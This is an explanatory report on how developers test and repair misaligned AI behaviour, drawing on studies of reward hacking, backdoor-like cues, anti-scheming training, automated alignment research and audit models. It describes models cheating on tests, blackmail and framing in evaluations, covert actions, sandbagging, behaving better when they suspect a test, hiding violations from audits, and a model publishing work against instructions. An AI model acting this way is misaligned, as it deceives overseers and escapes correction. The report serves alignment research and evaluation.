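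A different remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable on these tasks, then removes the instruction before release. A model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to disregard instructions in general, and the permission is meant to make this less likely. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the wider misbehaviour disappeared, although the model still learned to cheat. The developer would therefore still have to fix the graders.

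In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat were cheating nearly every time by the end. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether a model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

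Without a remedy, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. With an inoculation prompt, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same remedy, so its effect may depend on the model or the details of the training.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then expressed this view in interviews and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than unprotected models. A developer who had only interviewed the model would have thought the training had worked.

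Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with three remedies for misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training data. One remedy is to mix the bad data with a larger amount of harmless data. They tested this with recipes that contained poison only if they contained fish, and with insecure code mixed into ordinary conversations. They then asked the trained models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the bad data.

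| Model and training data | Misbehaviour without a cue | Misbehaviour with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | Up to 8.7% on three questions about fishing or the sea |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer in a code format |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% when asked to answer in a code format |

Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models trained on insecure code could pass the ordinary test but still misbehave when the prompt looked like programming. After inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also bring back the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite.

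These experiments were small and artificial. The remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when a cue was present, and inoculation left less misbehaviour when the training data included reasoning or came from the model itself, as it probably would in a developer's own reinforcement learning. But the results show why a repair needs tests that resemble the original training. If the coding agent learned to overclaim while working on Python projects, it might pass tests on other kinds of project and still overclaim on Python ones.

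### Repairs that wear off

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after a repair. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether repairs survive this further training. The researchers taught OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to wrong answers, then tried several ways to stop the cheating.

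The researchers measured cheating by how often a model switched to the wrong answer given in a hint, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the hint. The original model switched 26.1% of the time and the cheating model 70.3%.

| Repair method | Cheating after repair | After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After training on 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
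| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

All three methods initially reduced cheating below the original model's level. But the models repaired with the two standard methods cheated roughly twice as often after further training on unrelated material, which a customer might do without meaning to undo the repair.

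Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has started to misbehave may carry on. PEARL, the researchers' own method, starts some practice attempts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. PEARL's effects did not always last longest. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

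He and colleagues also checked whether a repaired model could still do its job. On Qwen3-4B, a method that trains the model away from its bad examples cut cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. Cheating fell because the model had largely stopped giving coherent answers, so measuring only cheating would have made the repair look successful.

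How well a repair lasted also depended on the failure. He et al. trained another copy of gpt-oss-20b on insecure code, which made it misbehave in 29.5% of answers to general questions. Supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.8%, and later training on unrelated reasoning barely changed it. Training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8%, but it stayed below 2% when the model had been repaired with PEARL.

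### Better behaviour or better test-taking

A repair can pass a wide range of new tests and still be hard to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid "covert actions" such as lying, secretly breaking rules and sandbagging. They wrote rules against these actions and taught the models to think about the rules before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports results from 26 tests, which covered situations well beyond those in the training.

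After the training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models write more explicitly about being in a test. The improvement could therefore have come from following the rules more closely, recognising tests more often, or both.

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to tell these explanations apart. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. Because the researchers had made these changes themselves, the difference was evidence that thinking about a test caused some of the good behaviour.

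The experiment did not show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Suppose the trained model acts covertly 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, it will act covertly in about 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will act covertly in about 4.8% of those. That could still be a large improvement on the untrained model, but the rate in real use would be about eleven times the rate in the tests.

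Removing a remark also may not remove the suspicion behind it. The models sometimes cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify what they were doing, so some covert actions were not caused by a missing rule.

Two further experiments gave more direct evidence that the repair was incomplete. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Safety training suppressed the sabotage, but prompts designed to provoke it brought it back. In the other, they trained a repaired model further, only to improve its performance. Its covert actions increased again, and it referred to the rules less often.

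### Repairs that passed new tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents read earlier research, wrote training methods and tested them on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

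For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and only 5% on a third would score 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

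Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw. On these benchmarks, the highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and reduced most of the failures in open-ended audits with Petri. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised. A repair that a developer builds around a single incident may also fail to generalise.

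A failure counted as "mitigated" if it became less frequent, even if much of it remained. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a larger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits. The released model scored 72%. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which addresses one weakness of the anti-scheming results. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on these same audits, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it is.

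The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported for the failures came from these attempts.

The study did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the failures it covered were ones researchers already knew how to measure. A failure as rare as the coding agent's false report would rarely affect a benchmark score, so the agents would have nothing to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome for research that is hard to check, in which people and AI agents both miss an error and the developer wrongly believes it has solved the problem.

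### Getting a repair into use

In October 2026, outside evaluators reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI can change its own systems without waiting for anyone to install an update. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a repaired version, but it can't recall the old one.

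Even for traditional open-source software, downstream developers and users fail to install patches more often than not, according to Seger and colleagues. Some don't know that a patch exists, and others find that it doesn't work with the rest of their software.

Users also have a reason to refuse repairs to AI models. An ordinary software patch usually benefits the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes something the model could do. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, may keep an old version that allows it. Such users may even keep quiet about a flaw so that nobody fixes it.

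Users can also remove safeguards outside the model. Seger and colleagues note that deleting one line of code was enough to turn off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Because fine-tuning can accidentally undo a repair, a company that adapts a model would need to repeat the developer's safety tests after each round of training.

### Patching one failure at a time

OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model after the model published its results on GitHub against instructions. The company built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better, added monitoring that could pause a session, and gave users more control over long tasks. These repairs led to a dispute about how far a developer should go after finding a failure.

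OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored access and said it had not seen any serious circumvention since.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but he doesn't accept that it fixed the main problem. He doubts that the model simply forgot its instructions. He thinks it put completing the task ahead of what the user wanted, so if one route were blocked, it would try another. He says a developer that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find routes nobody anticipated.

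OpenAI argues that some failures appear only in use, so developers should release models gradually and learn from problems, an approach called iterative deployment. Finding failures early, in limited use, gives the developer a chance to pause the model and respond. Mowshowitz agrees that this can work if the developer uses the incidents to find the underlying problem.

They therefore disagree mainly about whether the repairs fix the underlying cause. Suppose a model's tendency to work around obstacles can appear in 200 kinds of situation, and OpenAI has seen 20 of them. If each repair applies only to the situation that prompted it, the problem remains in the other 180. If training on the 20 changes the tendency itself, the problem may also disappear from most of the rest. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that training can have this broader effect when the examples are varied, although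 their models were much smaller and the failures they studied were better understood.

OpenAI's replay could not settle this, because it used situations where the model had already failed. It also showed that the safeguards caught more attempts, which doesn't mean the model made fewer. A better test would use unfamiliar obstacles and count attempts as well as successes.

Later events fit both views. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in internal tests in September, so OpenAI had not eliminated this kind of failure from its models. But the tests caught the problem before release, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect.

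### Stronger audits and better hiding

Monitoring can contain a failure whose cause nobody has removed, but it may also change what the remaining failures look like. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend hiding it. A simplified version gives the agent's expected benefit from a violation as:

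benefit = g − k − q × d × S

Here g is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, k is what it gives up to hide the violation, q is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit finds the evidence, and S is the penalty. The agent breaks the rule if the benefit of doing so is greater than the benefit of obeying, which is zero here.

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100. Hiding the violation costs 4 and reduces an audit's chance of finding the evidence from 100% to 10%.

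| Chance of an audit | Benefit if open | Benefit if hidden | What the agent does | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 5.7 | Breaks the rule openly | 3% |
| 20% | −10 | 4 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 2% |
| 70% | −60 | −1 | Obeys | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 3% to 20% makes this agent harder to catch. The extra audits may still be worthwhile, because they deter agents with less to gain. An agent that gains only 5 would break the rule at the lower audit rate and obey at the higher one. But the remaining violations are better hidden, so a developer that sees fewer alarms can't assume violations have fallen by as much.

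In the full model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the developer can make the penalty large enough. If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty will deter it. The developer then has to protect the evidence, make it harder to hide, or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

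Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and an agent that stopped would get no credit. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would also leave them with no credit, so they had nothing to lose by trying something forbidden. If an agent got some credit for stopping and admitting it can't solve the task, it would risk losing that credit by trying something forbidden.

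The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and real agents may not weigh penalties as they do in its model. *Truthgate* (2026) offers some evidence against the prediction about hiding. It tested a Claude Sonnet model on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Adding one sentence that announced a reviewer or a recording removed most of the cheating, and the remaining cheating did not move to a channel that the instructions described as unwatched.

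A sentence that only stated the norm also worked, so the model may have responded more to the reminder than to the risk of getting caught. The same may be true of Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used one model and one wording for each condition. It can't show what a model would do after long training that rewarded it for hiding its cheating.

*Truthgate* also recommends giving the reviewer a signed record that the agent can't alter, which would help meet Gans and Holden's condition that evidence survives. For the coding agent, the testing software could write its log outside the agent's workspace.

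### When a problem is resolved

When a failure is rare, it takes a lot of testing to show that a repair worked. By the rule of three, the company would need to run about 600,000 ordinary tasks without a false report to show that the coding agent's failure rate had fallen tenfold.

Diagnosis can greatly reduce the number of tests this takes. Once the company knows that a missing component causes the false report, it can remove that component in every test. If 300 of these tests produce no false report, the failure rate when the component is missing is probably below 1%. Since the component is missing in only one task in 20,000, the rate across all tasks would be below one in two million. That figure covers only false reports with this cause.

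A developer would have good reason to call a problem resolved if it met these criteria:

1. **Cause:** The developer can explain what caused the failure and has used the explanation to predict where else it would occur. If it has only contained the failure, it says so.
2. **New tests:** The failure has become rare enough for the harm it could do, on tests that nobody used to develop the repair. Some of these resemble the data or situation in which the failure arose.
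3. **Real use:** The improvement also appears in comparable real tasks, where the model has no particular reason to suspect a test.
4. **Durability:** The repair survives the kinds of training that the developer and its customers are likely to do next.
5. **Side effects:** The model can still do its work, and the repair has not replaced one failure with another.
6. **Visibility:** Monitors can still see the evidence they relied on before the repair, so a fall in alarms is unlikely to mean only that the model hides the failure better.
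7. **Independent checking:** People who did not make the repair have repeated the important tests and can report a failure.
8. **Adoption:** The repair has reached the systems in use. For an open-weight model, the developer may be able to show this only for the copies it runs itself, and the problem remains unresolved in any old copies that people still use.
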